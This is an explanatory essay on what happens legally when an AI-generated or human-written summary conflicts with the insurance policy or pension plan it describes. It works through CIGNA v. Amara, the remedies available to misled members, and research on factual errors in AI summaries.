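# When an AI-generated summary conflicts with the contract or policy it summarizes

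## What a summary is, what a binding document is, and how the two come apart

Pension plans, insurance policies, leases and airline fare rules are long, and most of the people they bind never read them through. These people rely on a summary, a shorter text that describes what the longer one provides. A court usually enforces the longer text, which makes it the binding document. When the two conflict, someone who acted on the summary may lose money, and a court may have to decide who bears the loss.

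Employers, insurers and public offices have written summaries for decades. AI models now write them too, often producing a new one for each reader or question. *AI Chatbots Reshape Car Insurance Buying, But Policy Documents Remain Key* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) cites a ServiceNow survey in which 80% of Indian consumers used AI chatbots for tasks such as checking on a complaint or getting product recommendations. ServiceNow sells customer-service software, so it has an interest in reporting high use. Experts in the same article warned that a chatbot can explain a policy's terms but cannot replace the policy or the insurer's own confirmation.

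### The water-damage policy

The main form of a hypothetical household policy covers sudden and accidental water damage, such as a burst pipe, and excludes damage from gradual leaks. An endorsement, which is an added page that changes the policy, restores up to $10,000 of cover for slow leaks that the owner could not have noticed. The owner reads an AI-generated summary containing the sentence "water damage is covered" and cancels a separate leak policy with another company. Months later, a plumber finds that a pipe behind the kitchen wall has been dripping since the spring. Repairs cost $30,000. The insurer pays $10,000 under the endorsement, and the cancelled policy would have paid the other $20,000.

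Most real home policies likewise cover a burst pipe but not a slow leak, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *When are water damage and mold covered by insurance?* The details vary, though. The standard homeowners form from ISO, a company that drafts model policies for US insurers, has had no exclusion for repeated seepage in 30 years, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Many insurers write such an exclusion into their own policies or attach one to the ISO form, some with an exception for hidden damage. Homeowners can also buy endorsements that add cover. The insurance agency Goosehead's guide, *water coverages explained*, describes one for slow drips that go unnoticed for more than 14 days.

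An endorsement becomes part of the insurance contract and takes precedence over the original terms, according to the NAIC's *Do You Know How to Use an Insurance Rider or Endorsement?* (2020), a consumer guide from the association of US state insurance regulators. The binding document is therefore the main form plus the endorsement, and anyone who reads only the main form will get the changed terms wrong.

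The owner is $20,000 short. That sum, less the premiums saved by cancelling, is the owner's reliance loss, which is what a person loses by acting on a summary that turns out to be wrong. The policy with its endorsement clearly governs here, so under the contract the insurer owes $10,000. The owner may have a separate claim over the misleading sentence, even though the policy never promised the money. But a valid claim does not settle who ends up bearing the loss. An insurer that compensates the owner may recover the sum from the software company behind its chatbot, the maker of the summary may have no money, or the owner may decide that $20,000 is not worth a lawsuit.

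A ruling on one of these questions can leave the others open. In *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the summary of a pension plan is not part of the plan. The majority then discussed at length how misled employees might still recover.

### Kinds of conflict

A summary conflicts with its binding document when it contradicts the document or misleads by leaving out an important term. Five faults can cause a conflict.

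| Fault | What is wrong | Example for the invented policy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The summary and the binding document cannot both be right | "The policy excludes burst pipes" |
| Material omission | The summary lacks a condition, exclusion or limit that would have changed a reasonable reader's decision | "Water damage is covered", with no mention of gradual leaks |
| Invented term | The summary contains a right, duty or limit that appears nowhere in the binding document | "The insurer pays for a hotel during repairs" |
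| Outdated version | The summary matches an earlier text of the binding document | "The policy excludes all gradual leaks", true until the insurer added the endorsement |
| General statement, wrong for this reader | The summary is right about most documents of the type and wrong about this one | "Home insurance does not pay for slow leaks" |

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an AI-simplified insurance clause can differ in legal meaning from the original. The researchers had a GPT-4 model rewrite 297 sentences from French-language Canadian insurance forms in plainer words, and asked five law students to look for legal errors. The error types include adding cover for a risk the clause never mentions, dropping the maximum the insurer will pay, and misstating the duty to report a claim promptly. The students' scores for how well a rewrite kept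 the legal meaning agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, so even readers with legal training may disagree about whether a conflict exists.

Changing one word can make a summary contradict its source. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, including the "negation flip", in which the model inverts or drops a "not". Softened wording is harder to spot. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about Canadian case law, records an answer that had "may not" where the source had "shall not". A homeowner who reads that the insurer "may not pay" for a slow leak could think payment is possible when the policy rules it out.

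AI-generated summaries may invent content more often than they misstate what the source says. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested summaries of book-length texts and found that 95% of the faithfulness errors were additions with no basis in the source, while 5% misrepresented its content. The proportion may not hold for contracts or current models.

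A summary can also become outdated when the policy changes. The NAIC explains that insurers issue endorsements mid-term as well as at purchase and renewal, so a summary that was accurate in March can be wrong by June. A printed booklet usually carries a date, but a generated summary may not show which version of the policy it was based on.

It is hard to blame anyone for a correct general statement. The Texas Department of Insurance accurately tells homeowners that policies "usually won't cover damage from gradual leaks". But the owner in the invented case has an endorsement, and might never claim the $10,000 after trusting the general rule. Errors that understate cover also cost money, but they probably reach court less often because a reader who never claims may never learn of the mistake.

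### Faithfulness, and why it is not enough

Much research on generated summaries concerns faithfulness. A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. Pawar and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if the source contradicts it or does not support it.

Whether "Water damage is covered" is faithful to the policy depends on how it is read. If it means all water damage, the policy does not support it, and it is an example of what Pawar and colleagues call over-generalisation, the broadening of a narrow claim. If it means some water damage, it is true. The sentence "the policy covers sudden and accidental water damage, such as a burst pipe" is faithful on any reading, but the owner could still cancel the leak policy after reading it, because it doesn't mention that the insurer treats a slow drip differently.

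Omission, then, is the main way a faithful summary can mislead. It is also hard to catch because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A checker can find support in the policy for every sentence of the summary and never come across the omitted exclusion. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI checkers tested on medical notes.

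Faithfulness also depends on which text the model received. If it received the main form without the endorsement, the summary "the policy does not cover gradual leaks" is faithful to the form but wrong about the contract. Synonyms can also introduce errors, because words that mean the same thing in conversation can have different meanings in law. Beauchemin and colleagues note that in Quebec law a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so a rewrite that swaps the words reads naturally but changes what the clause covers. They use the term "legal gap" for the difference between what the reader understands and what would hold up in court.

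### Who made the summary

Nothing so far has depended on where the owner's summary came from. The owner's chances of recovering the money do.

The issuer, here the insurer, is the party that owes obligations under the binding document. It may produce the summary itself, for example with a chatbot on its website. An insurer that does this holds the full policy, knows which endorsements the owner bought, and profits from the sale.

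The issuer may instead leave the work to a vendor or agent, such as a software company that runs the chatbot or a broker who sells the policy. Whether the issuer is responsible for their mistakes then depends largely on agency law, the rules for when one party's words count as another's. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing separately in the U.S. Supreme Court case, thought a court might rewrite a contract because of a third party's misstatement if the third party was the agent of someone who had made the contract.

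An outside service has no such tie to the issuer. A search engine, for example, chooses to publish a summary when it places a generated answer above its links, but it has no obligations under the policy and may never have seen the policy owner's copy.

Finally, the owner may upload the policy to a general-purpose model and ask about leaks. The owner chooses which pages to include and how to word the question, and the insurer does not know that the summary exists.

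Homeowners can now get quotes from the insurer Plymouth Rock Home Assurance by chatting with ChatGPT, as Simpson reported in *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026). If a homeowner then asks about slow leaks in the same chat, it could be hard to tell whether the answer is the insurer's, a vendor's or OpenAI's.

Most of the law developed around summaries that a person wrote and an issuer or its agent provided. Its reasons for protecting a reader who trusted the issuer apply fairly easily to a summary from the issuer's chatbot, but they have little application to one that the reader generated alone.

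### Legal remedies

The policy pays only $10,000, so the owner needs another legal route to the remaining $20,000. Four such routes come up repeatedly in disputes over summaries.

Estoppel holds a party to a statement if someone else reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The owner would have to prove that they acted on the summary, and the court would then treat the insurer as though the policy covered slow leaks in full.

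In reformation, a court rewrites the document itself to match what the parties agreed or what one side led the other to believe. Courts normally require proof of fraud or a mistake first, and they then enforce the rewritten document.

Surcharge is a court order that makes a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for others) pay for the loss its breach of duty caused. It suits a pension administrator better than a home insurer. In the U.S. Supreme Court's view, an employee who seeks surcharge must show actual harm but need not have relied on the summary.

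Negligent misrepresentation is a claim for damages against someone who carelessly gave false or misleading information to a person they owed a duty of care, if that person reasonably relied on it. The claim doesn't change the policy, and it can be brought against whoever made the summary, even if someone else issued the policy. A Canadian tribunal applied it to Air Canada in 2024 over a chatbot's wrong answer about fares, as Beauchemin and colleagues mention.

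The amount the owner recovers can depend on the remedy. Suppose the leak policy that the owner cancelled would have paid only $5,000. Estoppel aims to put the owner in the position they would be in if the summary had been true and the summarized policy had covered the slow leak in full, so they would receive the whole $20,000. Damages for negligent misrepresentation generally aim to put the owner in the position they would be in if nobody had misled them, so they would receive $5,000 minus the premiums they saved by cancelling the leak policy.

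### Why a summary has to leave things out

Making every summary binding would avoid the need for these remedies. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that rule for pension plans and warned that administrators would write summaries in legal language for fear of losing any term they left out. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion compares a will with the summary of a will. Justice Scalia, who agreed on this point, wrote that "the minor omissions appropriate for a summary would risk revising the plan".

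That argument justifies minor omissions, but Breyer added that administrators must still provide complete and accurate summaries. It is hard to know which omissions are minor. Most of the exclusions in a household policy would never have mattered to the owner in the invented case. The exclusion for gradual leaks mattered because the owner was about to cancel a second policy, which the author of a single booklet for thousands of policyholders could not have known.

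Part of this reasoning applies to generated summaries. Readers have little patience for forty caveats, whether from a model or a lawyer, and an insurer that had to honour every sentence from its chatbot would probably add so many warnings that people stopped reading them. But unlike a booklet, whose text is fixed, a chatbot can ask the owner why the question matters, learn of the plan to cancel the leak policy, and mention the exclusion that affects it. An insurer whose chatbot left out the coverage terms could not easily blame lack of space, since they fit in 16 words: "Sudden leaks in full, slow hidden leaks up to $10,000, other slow leaks not at all."

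## CIGNA v. Amara: a pension summary that left out the losses

In 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its employees' pension plan. It described the new plan to them as an improvement and did not mention several ways they could lose from the change. Janice Amara and other employees sued. The Supreme Court's 2011 decision is still the starting point in the United States when the summary of an employee benefit plan conflicts with the plan itself.

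### What US law requires of a pension summary

ERISA, the 1974 statute that governs most private employers' benefit plans, requires a plan's administrator to give every member a summary plan description (SPD). Under section 102 of the act (*29 U.S.C. § 1022*, 2022), the SPD must be understandable to an average member and "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive to reasonably apprise" members of their rights and obligations. Its required contents include the circumstances in which a member can lose benefits or fail to qualify for them.

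Under a U.S. Department of Labor rule, *Style and format of summary plan description* (1977), an administrator may not obscure exceptions and limits or make them look unimportant. They must be at least as prominent as the benefits, including in captions and type size. The administrator may put a limit on a different page from the benefit it restricts, but must then give the limit's page number next to the benefit.

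These requirements go beyond faithfulness, which the word "accurate" covers. The word "comprehensive" also rules out material omissions, and the rule on prominence prohibits mentioning an exclusion only in a subordinate clause on the last page. The page reference lets a reader check the summary. A developer could test a generated summary against the same requirements.

The hard part is deciding which limits to include. As Wiedenbeck (2025) explains in *Inconceivable?*, a law professor's study of ERISA disclosures, a companion regulation requires a summary to warn about limits on benefits that a member "might otherwise reasonably expect" from its description. A more generous description therefore needs more exceptions. For example, a warning about slow leaks is more important if the summary says "water damage is covered" than if it says "burst pipes are covered."

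For generated summaries, it is better to treat the standard as a minimum. It refers to the average member, but a chatbot answers one reader, whose situation may be unusual.

### The change of plan

Until the end of 1997, CIGNA promised its employees a pension for life. Each year of work added either 2% of their average salary over the final three years, for up to 30 years, or 1⅔% of their average over the final five, for up to 35 years, depending on when they had joined. A full career brought a pension of close to 60% of salary, or about $96,000 a year for someone earning $160,000. Many employees could also retire at 55 on a somewhat smaller pension.

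The new plan gave each employee an account. Each year CIGNA would add between 3% and 8.5% of the employee's salary, and the balance would earn interest slightly above the five-year Treasury rate, but never less than 4.5% or more than 9%. At retirement the employee could take the money as a lump sum or use it to buy an annuity, which pays a regular income for life.

Most employees had already earned some pension under the old plan. CIGNA promised to open each new account with a deposit equal to the value of that pension. It also guaranteed that retiring employees would receive either the pension they had earned by the end of 1997 or the new account, whichever was greater.

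About 25,000 members learned of this in stages. A newsletter announced the change in November 1997. A "retirement kit" followed in December, and the SPDs came out in October 1998 and September 1999, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2010), which supported the employees.

### One employee's pension, step by step

The U.S. Supreme Court used the example of an employee who joined CIGNA in January 1991, on his 25th birthday, and earned an average of $100,000 a year over the five years before the change.

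1. By January 1, 1998 he had worked seven years. Seven times 1⅔% of $100,000 is $11,667, so the old plan owed him $11,667 a year for life from 2031, when he would turn 65.
2. If annuities in 2031 paid 7%, an annuity of that size would cost about $120,500.
3. At 5% interest, about $24,000 would grow to $120,500 over the 33 years in between. The opening deposit should therefore have been about $24,000.

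CIGNA deposited less to pay for a benefit that the old lifetime annuity did not offer. If an employee died before retirement, his survivors would now receive the account. CIGNA therefore multiplied the deposit by the probability that the employee would live to retire. For the man in the example, that probability was 90%, which reduced his deposit to less than $22,000. He received a form of life insurance in return, but he might not have wanted it, and he could not weigh the exchange without knowing about it.

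The assumption about interest mattered more. If rates averaged 4% until 2031 and annuities then paid 6%, the annuity would cost about $129,500, and CIGNA would have had to deposit $35,500 to reach that sum. A deposit of $24,000 would grow to only about $87,600 and buy roughly $8,000 a year. The new plan moved this risk from CIGNA to the employee. In its $8,000 figure, the Court seems to have ignored the 4.5% floor on interest, which appears a few pages earlier in the opinion. With the floor, the same deposit would buy about $9,200 a year, still a fifth less than he had earned.

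The guarantee meant that he would still get his $11,667 a year, but another year at CIGNA added nothing to his retirement income until new contributions had helped his account catch up with the pension he already had. Pension specialists call this "wear away". The employees who sued needed six to ten years for their accounts to catch up, and the Justice Department noted that some employees' accounts never did.

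By January 1998 Amara had earned the right to $1,833 a month from age 55. CIGNA left early-retirement rights out when it calculated her opening deposit, which would have bought her $900 a month at that age.

### False statements and missing ones

The Court called CIGNA's descriptions incomplete and inaccurate, but it did not distinguish those that contradicted the plan from those that misled by leaving things out.

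| What CIGNA told employees | What the plan did | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The opening deposit "represent[ed] the full value" of the pension earned before 1998 | The deposit left out early-retirement rights and included a reduction for the chance of death | False |
| Employees would "see the growth" in their total retirement benefits every year | Benefits stood still during wear-away | False for the employees affected |
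| The company would not get "cost savings" from the change | The new plan saved $10 million a year | False about the plan, though CIGNA later said it spent the money on other benefits |
| The plan offered "the same benefit security" | Employees took on the risk of falling interest rates | Misleading by omission |
| Each dollar of credit "is a dollar of retirement benefits" | This was true of the account, but a credit added nothing to an employee's retirement income during wear-away | Misleading by omission |
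| The plan would "significantly enhance" the retirement program | A significant number of employees were worse off | Misleading by omission |

Wear-away resulted from the "greater of" guarantee combined with an employee's age, pay and opening deposit, and with interest rates, so a generated summary could easily miss it. The summary could accurately state that employees receive the greater of two amounts but omit that some would work for years without gaining any additional benefit. Someone has to calculate a particular employee's benefits to see this.

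The trial court found that CIGNA misled its employees on purpose. Employees and a focus group had asked for individual comparisons of the two plans, but an internal document recorded a focus "on NOT providing employees before and after samples". According to the Justice Department's brief, CIGNA did this because protests had led other employers to drop or scale back similar changes. CIGNA also had good reason to think employees would read what it sent them, since 92% of those who responded to its own survey reported reading the retirement material thoroughly.

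### The rule before 2011

In 2008 the trial court ordered CIGNA to pay what its summaries had described. The court replaced "the greater of A or B" with "A plus B", where A is the old pension as of 1997 and B is the new account without the opening deposit. The man in the example would receive both his $11,667 a year and everything CIGNA had added to his account since 1998.

This was in line with the case law of the time. By the Justice Department's count, at least ten federal courts of appeals had held that an SPD could override the formal plan. Only employees could use this rule, to claim better terms in an SPD; an employer could not enforce worse ones. Most of these courts also disregarded disclaimers. Under that approach, the statement in CIGNA's SPDs that the underlying documents controlled would not have protected the company.

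Courts differed on what an employee had to prove. In *Burke v. Kodak* (2003), the appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut required employees to show only that they were likely harmed, and the employer could rebut this with evidence that the error was harmless. CIGNA wanted each employee to prove that they had relied on the summary plan description (SPD).

The Justice Department defended the likely-harm rule based on the statute. ERISA requires administrators to follow the documents that govern a plan, to the extent they are consistent with ERISA, and the department counted the SPD among those documents. ERISA also requires the SPD to be accurate. The department argued that refusing a benefit promised in the SPD makes the SPD inaccurate, so an administrator should follow the SPD when the documents conflict.

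The weakness in this argument is that section 102 requires the summary to match the plan. When the two differ, the natural conclusion is that the summary is bad. Concluding that the plan must change to match the summary takes a further step.

The department's practical reasons were better. The SPD is the only description of the plan that every member receives automatically and for free, and many never see another. Pensions are part of members' pay, and an employer should expect them to rely on its description of that pay, much as members of a group insurance policy rely on their certificates. Reliance is also hard to prove. Many employees learn about their benefits from colleagues who have read the booklet, and an employee's widow can seldom show what he read or how he acted on it.

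Some of this also applies to an employer's chatbot, which may be the only source an employee consults. The point about colleagues applies less well, because a faulty booklet gives the whole workforce the same error, while a chatbot may give a wrong answer to one person that no colleague sees. However, a stored transcript would establish what the employee read, which is often the hardest thing to prove about a booklet.

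### The words "under the plan"

All eight justices who took part in the case rejected the idea that an SPD's statements are plan terms merely because the law requires an SPD. Justice Breyer's majority opinion gave three reasons. The first was that section 102 describes an SPD as informing members of their rights "under the plan", which suggests that the SPD is not itself part of the plan.

The Justice Department had tried to preempt this argument by pointing out that ERISA describes the formal plan document in similar language, as the instrument "under which the plan was established or is operated". By the Court's logic, the formal document would not be the plan either. The opinion does not answer this objection, but the Court's reading still seems more natural, because a legal duty to describe a plan accurately implies that the plan exists apart from the description.

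This reason is an interpretation of ERISA, so it doesn't apply directly to home insurance or air fares. The idea behind it applies more widely, because a reader who knows that a text is a summary also knows that another document exists. A chatbot's answer can make that less clear. A customer who asks an insurer's chatbot about leaks and reads "yes, you're covered" may reasonably take the reply as the company's own promise, because nothing in it refers to another document.

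### Sponsor and administrator

ERISA separates the roles of plan sponsor, usually the employer, and plan administrator. The sponsor writes the plan and sets the procedure for amending it. The administrator runs the plan and sends out the summary plan description (SPD). The Court reasoned that if the SPD were binding, an administrator could change the plan just by describing it differently.

At CIGNA the separation between employer and administrator was a formality, because the company filled both roles. The Court acknowledged this but replied that the same company does not always fill both. According to Wiedenbeck, it usually does. The Justice Department added that ERISA requires the administrator to "furnish" the SPD without specifying who drafts it. The Court's reasoning is therefore strongest in the less common case where an independent administrator has made a mistake that the employer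 could not have prevented.

It is a stronger reason not to treat a generated summary as the contract. No employer's amendment procedure lets a model change the plan by answering a question. If the answers set the terms, two employees who phrased the same question differently could end up with different pensions under one plan. The plan's terms therefore stay as they were, but an employer that chose the chatbot and gave it to its staff might still owe them something for a wrong answer.

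### Did binding summaries become unreadable?

The Court's remaining reason was its fear that administrators would fill a binding summary with legal language. There is evidence on this prediction, because courts had been enforcing SPDs since the mid-1980s.

Wiedenbeck's history largely supports the Court. After an appeals court held an employer to its SPD in 1985, benefits lawyers took notice, and employers began to turn their SPDs into what he calls liability shields. In *2005 communications to retirement plan participants* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2005), an advisory council to the department reported that attorneys were writing SPDs for other attorneys, and it blamed the court decisions. But five of the council's eleven witnesses presented the viewpoint of administrators, who had an interest in blaming the courts. A 2006 study from EBRI, a research institute on employee benefits, is more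 neutral. It found that the important passages in the SPDs of 40 health plans were written, on average, at the level of a first-year college student.

The binding force of SPDs was only one reason they were hard to read. Wiedenbeck cites studies, done before the defensive style became universal, that found benefit explanations too difficult for the average worker. And SPDs did not become short after the Court ruled. In 2024, Washington University in St. Louis, where Wiedenbeck teaches, had five health plans with SPDs of 156 to 167 single-spaced pages.

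His explanation is that employers can still face claims over a limit that the SPD left out, while almost nobody penalizes an SPD for being unreadable. The Labor Department announced in 1976 that it would not rule in advance on whether an SPD was understandable. Employers can also promote their plans through newsletters and presentations at little legal risk, because courts tend to assume that the long SPD gave employees fair notice of the limits. The Court was therefore probably right that making summaries binding leads to less readable ones, but if it hoped that its ruling would make them readable, it was wrong.

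Wiedenbeck considered whether the Labor Department could train an AI model to answer members' questions from the plan document in plain language, with the relevant clauses attached. An employer could use it instead of an SPD once tests showed that its answers were at least as accurate and complete as the existing SPD. He expected this to require substantial investment and thought the tools available in early 2025 were too unreliable.

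The design would relieve the tension that worried the Court, since a short answer can accompany the full text. But Amara's case suggests two problems. The existing SPD is a weak standard to measure against if it is as bad as CIGNA's was. The model would also work from the current plan, while CIGNA's employees needed a comparison with the old one. A present-day model could calculate the difference if it had both plans and the employee's details, but someone would have to supply them and know to ask.

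### Justice Scalia's reservations

The majority also discussed how misled employees might recover through reformation, estoppel or surcharge. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed that the SPD was not part of the plan and would have decided nothing more. Neither side had argued about reformation or surcharge, and he called the discussion "purely dicta", meaning remarks that bind no court. Judges have since disagreed about how much money plan members can recover based on that discussion.

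He doubted that reformation fitted the case at all, because it depends on what the parties intended when they made the contract. An SPD can arrive months after an employee has joined a plan, and a misstatement made then can't show what both sides meant at the start. This point is fair for most SPDs but weaker for CIGNA's campaign, which began before the new plan took effect and was the employees' main source of information about it. Similarly, a chatbot's answer may be evidence of what both sides understood an insurance policy to cover, but only if it was given before the customer bought the policy.

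Scalia also thought a surcharge would come to much less than "A plus B", because it would cover only the harm an employee actually suffered from the bad summary. He did not want to leave misled members with nothing. ERISA already lets a court strike down amendments that sharply reduce future benefits without proper notice. Striking down the new plan would not have helped Amara, because the trial court had accepted the earlier notice that froze the old plan. She and her colleagues would have had a frozen pension and no further contributions.

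### When the summary is the plan

The Court held that the terms of an SPD are not "necessarily" enforceable as terms of the plan, which leaves room for exceptions. One, which Scalia describes in his opinion, is that an SPD can amend a plan if the plan allows it. More commonly, the employer uses a single document as both the plan and the SPD.

For health plans, the SPD typically serves as the plan document, according to a 2017 finding by the Labor Department's advisory council that Wiedenbeck reports. If such an SPD omits an exclusion, the plan doesn't contain it either, and a member can sue for the benefit directly. Other summaries nearly duplicate the plan. The one in *Koehler v. Aetna Health* (2012) copied the plan's provisions word for word. The appeals court found the summary ambiguous about whether a patient needed approval before seeing an outside specialist, and it resolved the ambiguity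 in members' favor even though the plan gave the administrator the power to interpret its terms.

Anyone who asks a model to summarize a benefits booklet therefore needs to know whether the booklet is also the plan or only summarizes it. Under the Washington University SPD that Wiedenbeck quotes, the plan prevails over the SPD, and the SPD prevails over other benefit summaries. An AI-generated summary of that booklet would be a summary of a summary, so it could reproduce all 160 or so pages faithfully and still be wrong about what the plan pays. This risk does not arise when the booklet is also the plan.

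### What happened to the CIGNA employees

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the trial court again ordered "A plus B," this time by reforming the plan. The appeals court affirmed in 2014, holding that CIGNA's fraudulent summaries justified the change. The two sides then argued for years about how to calculate and pay the new benefits. In 2022 the appeals court upheld the trial court's refusal to hold CIGNA in contempt.

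Later employees have had less need for such a lawsuit because Congress amended ERISA in 2006. A company that has made this kind of switch since June 29, 2005 must give its employees at least what "A plus B" would provide, no matter how it describes the plan.

CIGNA's employees won because they could prove from the company's own documents that people there understood wear-away and decided not to explain it. If a chatbot had left wear-away out and nobody at the company had noticed, the employees' financial losses would have been the same, but fraud would have been far harder to prove.

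## Money for misled employees after Amara

Most errors in benefits booklets are probably careless, with no incriminating memo like CIGNA's to show a judge. Whether the member gets money then depends on which remedy the court will grant. Surcharge would help in the most cases, but the federal appeals courts disagree about it.

Section 502(a) of ERISA lists the lawsuits a plan member can bring. Subsection (a)(1)(B) covers benefits due under the plan's terms, which is no help if the benefit appears only in the summary. Subsection (a)(2) requires a fiduciary to repay losses it caused, but the money goes to the plan. That leaves subsection (a)(3), which allows a member to seek an injunction or "other appropriate equitable relief". Estoppel, reformation and surcharge are available only if they qualify as such relief.

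### One operation, three remedies

Suppose a member of an employer's health plan needs a knee operation. The plan pays the whole bill at hospitals in its network, and at most $20,000 at any other hospital. The SPD contains the sentence "the plan pays for surgery at any licensed hospital" and omits the cap. She has the operation at a local out-of-network hospital, which charges $50,000, so she owes $30,000. Travel to the nearest network hospital, a day's drive away, would have cost her $3,000.

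To win on estoppel, she must prove that she reasonably relied on the sentence and lost money as a result. The court would then hold the plan to the sentence and award her $30,000. Many courts also require "extraordinary circumstances" in benefits cases. Some refuse to apply estoppel against a clear plan term, and a cap stated in dollars is a very clear term.

For reformation, she must prove fraud or a qualifying mistake. The employer wanted a cap and wrote one into the plan, so only she was mistaken, and her mistake isn't enough unless the employer deceived her. If it did, a court can remove the cap, and she can claim the $30,000 as an ordinary benefit. She does not have to show that she would have gone elsewhere if she had known about the cap.

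To get surcharge, the employee must prove that a fiduciary breached its duty and that the breach caused her actual harm. An honest mistake can be a breach, because ERISA requires a fiduciary to act with the care and skill of a prudent person. Her harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the booklet had been accurate. She would have driven to the network hospital, so she gets $27,000. Under *Amara*, she doesn't need to have read the booklet herself.

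The table shows how her award changes with the facts. It assumes that the court accepts all three remedies and that she meets any extra conditions for estoppel.

| What happened | Estoppel | Reformation | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The administrator carelessly omitted the cap, and she chose the local hospital because of the SPD | $30,000 | Nothing | $27,000 |
| The administrator carelessly omitted the cap, and she acted on what a colleague had read in the SPD | Probably nothing | Nothing | $27,000 |
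| The employer hid the cap on purpose, and she chose the local hospital because of the SPD | $30,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 |
| The employer hid the cap on purpose, and she believed the SPD but would have used the local hospital anyway | Nothing | $30,000 | Nothing |

Surcharge never pays the most when another remedy is available. But in the second row it is probably her only remedy, and in the first row she would also depend on it if the court refused to apply estoppel against a clear cap.

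### Preemption of state-law claims

The homeowner with the leaking pipe could sue for negligent misrepresentation under state law, but the knee patient probably cannot, because section 514 of ERISA preempts, or displaces, state laws "insofar as they may now or hereafter relate to any employee benefit plan". Under the Supreme Court's broad interpretation, a state law relates to a plan if it has "a connection with or reference to" one. A state-law claim also cannot duplicate, supplement or replace the remedies in section 502(a).

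*Aldridge v. Regions Bank*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in July 2025, shows how the two rules combine. The plaintiffs were former senior employees of the restaurant chain Ruby Tuesday, and Regions Bank oversaw the trust that held money for their retirement benefits. The employees alleged that the bank failed to make the company fund the plans after a 2017 takeover, did not tell them about their right to a lump sum when the plans ended in 2019, and stopped paying benefits in 2020 on the company's spoken instruction. Ruby Tuesday then went bankrupt, and the trust's assets passed to the bankruptcy estate. The employees received a share in a settlement and sued the bank for the benefits they had lost.

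The employees asked for surcharge under ERISA and sued under state law for negligence, breach of contract, breach of trust and breach of fiduciary duty. The trial court dismissed the state claims as preempted and later rejected surcharge, and the Sixth Circuit agreed on both points. The employees asked the Supreme Court to review both rulings. In the second question of their petition, reproduced in SCOTUSblog's *Aldridge v. Regions Bank*, they describe a beneficiary left "without a remedy under either federal or state law".

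The US government sees no contradiction in that outcome. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in August 2026, cites *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs may not use state law to obtain remedies that Congress left out of ERISA. On this view, Congress chose not to provide a federal remedy, and states must respect that choice. The department adds that plan members can still sue to enforce the plan's terms. That is a fair answer for someone whose plan promised the money, but it doesn't help the knee patient, because her plan contains the cap.

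If surcharge is unavailable, she may recover nothing even if she proves that the SPD was wrong, that the administrator was careless, and that the error cost her $27,000.

### Whether surcharge is "equitable relief"

The word "equitable" refers to an old division between courts. Courts of law typically awarded damages, while courts of equity issued injunctions and supervised trusts. Federal courts merged the two systems decades before ERISA, but the Supreme Court still uses the division to decide what subsection (a)(3) allows.

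The leading case is *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993). Members of a pension plan sought money from a firm that had provided services to the plan but was not a fiduciary. The Court ruled against them, limiting "equitable relief" to the kinds of relief "typically available in equity", such as injunctions and restitution, and excluding compensatory damages.

*Amara* seemed to make an exception for fiduciaries. The Court wrote that equity courts had long ordered trustees to compensate beneficiaries for losses from a breach of trust, and that a plan fiduciary resembles a trustee. But it sent the case back without deciding what CIGNA's employees should receive. In *Montanile* (2016), a dispute over money a plan member had already spent, the Court wrote in a footnote that *Amara*'s discussion of subsection (a)(3) "was not essential to resolving that case" and that the Court's interpretation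 of equitable relief in *Mertens* "remains unchanged".

Two appeals courts have concluded from this that surcharge is unavailable. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), the Fourth Circuit held that surcharge and damages are "essentially equivalent", since both make a defendant pay for losses it caused. The Sixth Circuit followed *Rose* in *Aldridge*, treating the passage in *Amara* as dicta that conflict with *Mertens* and calling the employees' claim "damages under another label".

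Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit added an argument from the statute in her partial dissent in *Aramark Services, Incorporated Group Health Plan v. Aetna Life Insurance Company* (2025). Section 409 of ERISA expressly makes fiduciaries pay for losses, but only to the plan. Congress evidently knew how to require compensation, and it used narrower words in the provision for individual members. If "equitable relief" included compensation for every loss, the narrower wording would have no effect.

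According to the Department of Justice, the Second, Seventh, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits accept surcharge against fiduciaries. Some of these courts ruled after *Montanile*. The Eleventh Circuit conceded in *Gimeno v. NCHMD* (2022) that the passage in *Amara* was "likely dicta" but found it persuasive.

The majority in *Aramark* relied on who the defendant was. Judge Patrick Higginbotham pointed out that the defendants in *Mertens*, *Montanile* and two other Supreme Court cases, *Great-West* (2002) and *Sereboff* (2006), were not fiduciaries, while the defendant in *Amara* was. *Montanile* therefore did not change *Amara*'s reasoning about fiduciaries. The obvious objection is that "equitable relief" should mean the same thing whoever the defendant is. The department answers that the test depends on the basis of the claim and the nature of the remedy, and equity courts did treat trustees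 differently from outsiders.

The department also disputes that surcharge is the same remedy as damages. Surcharge grew out of the "accounting", in which a trustee had to report on the trust and hand over profits that belonged to it. A beneficiary who wanted to recover a loss could seek a surcharge without a full accounting. Surcharge does not cover emotional distress. A court can measure the loss as of the date of its order instead of the date of the breach, and may deduct an amount for the trustee's services. A trustee can also raise defenses specific to equity, such as the beneficiary's own misconduct or unreasonable delay in suing.

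These differences are real, but few would matter to the knee patient. She wants $27,000 for a hospital bill, and the amount would probably be the same whichever name the court gave the remedy. If we judge the remedy by what it does for the plaintiff, the Fourth Circuit has a good point.

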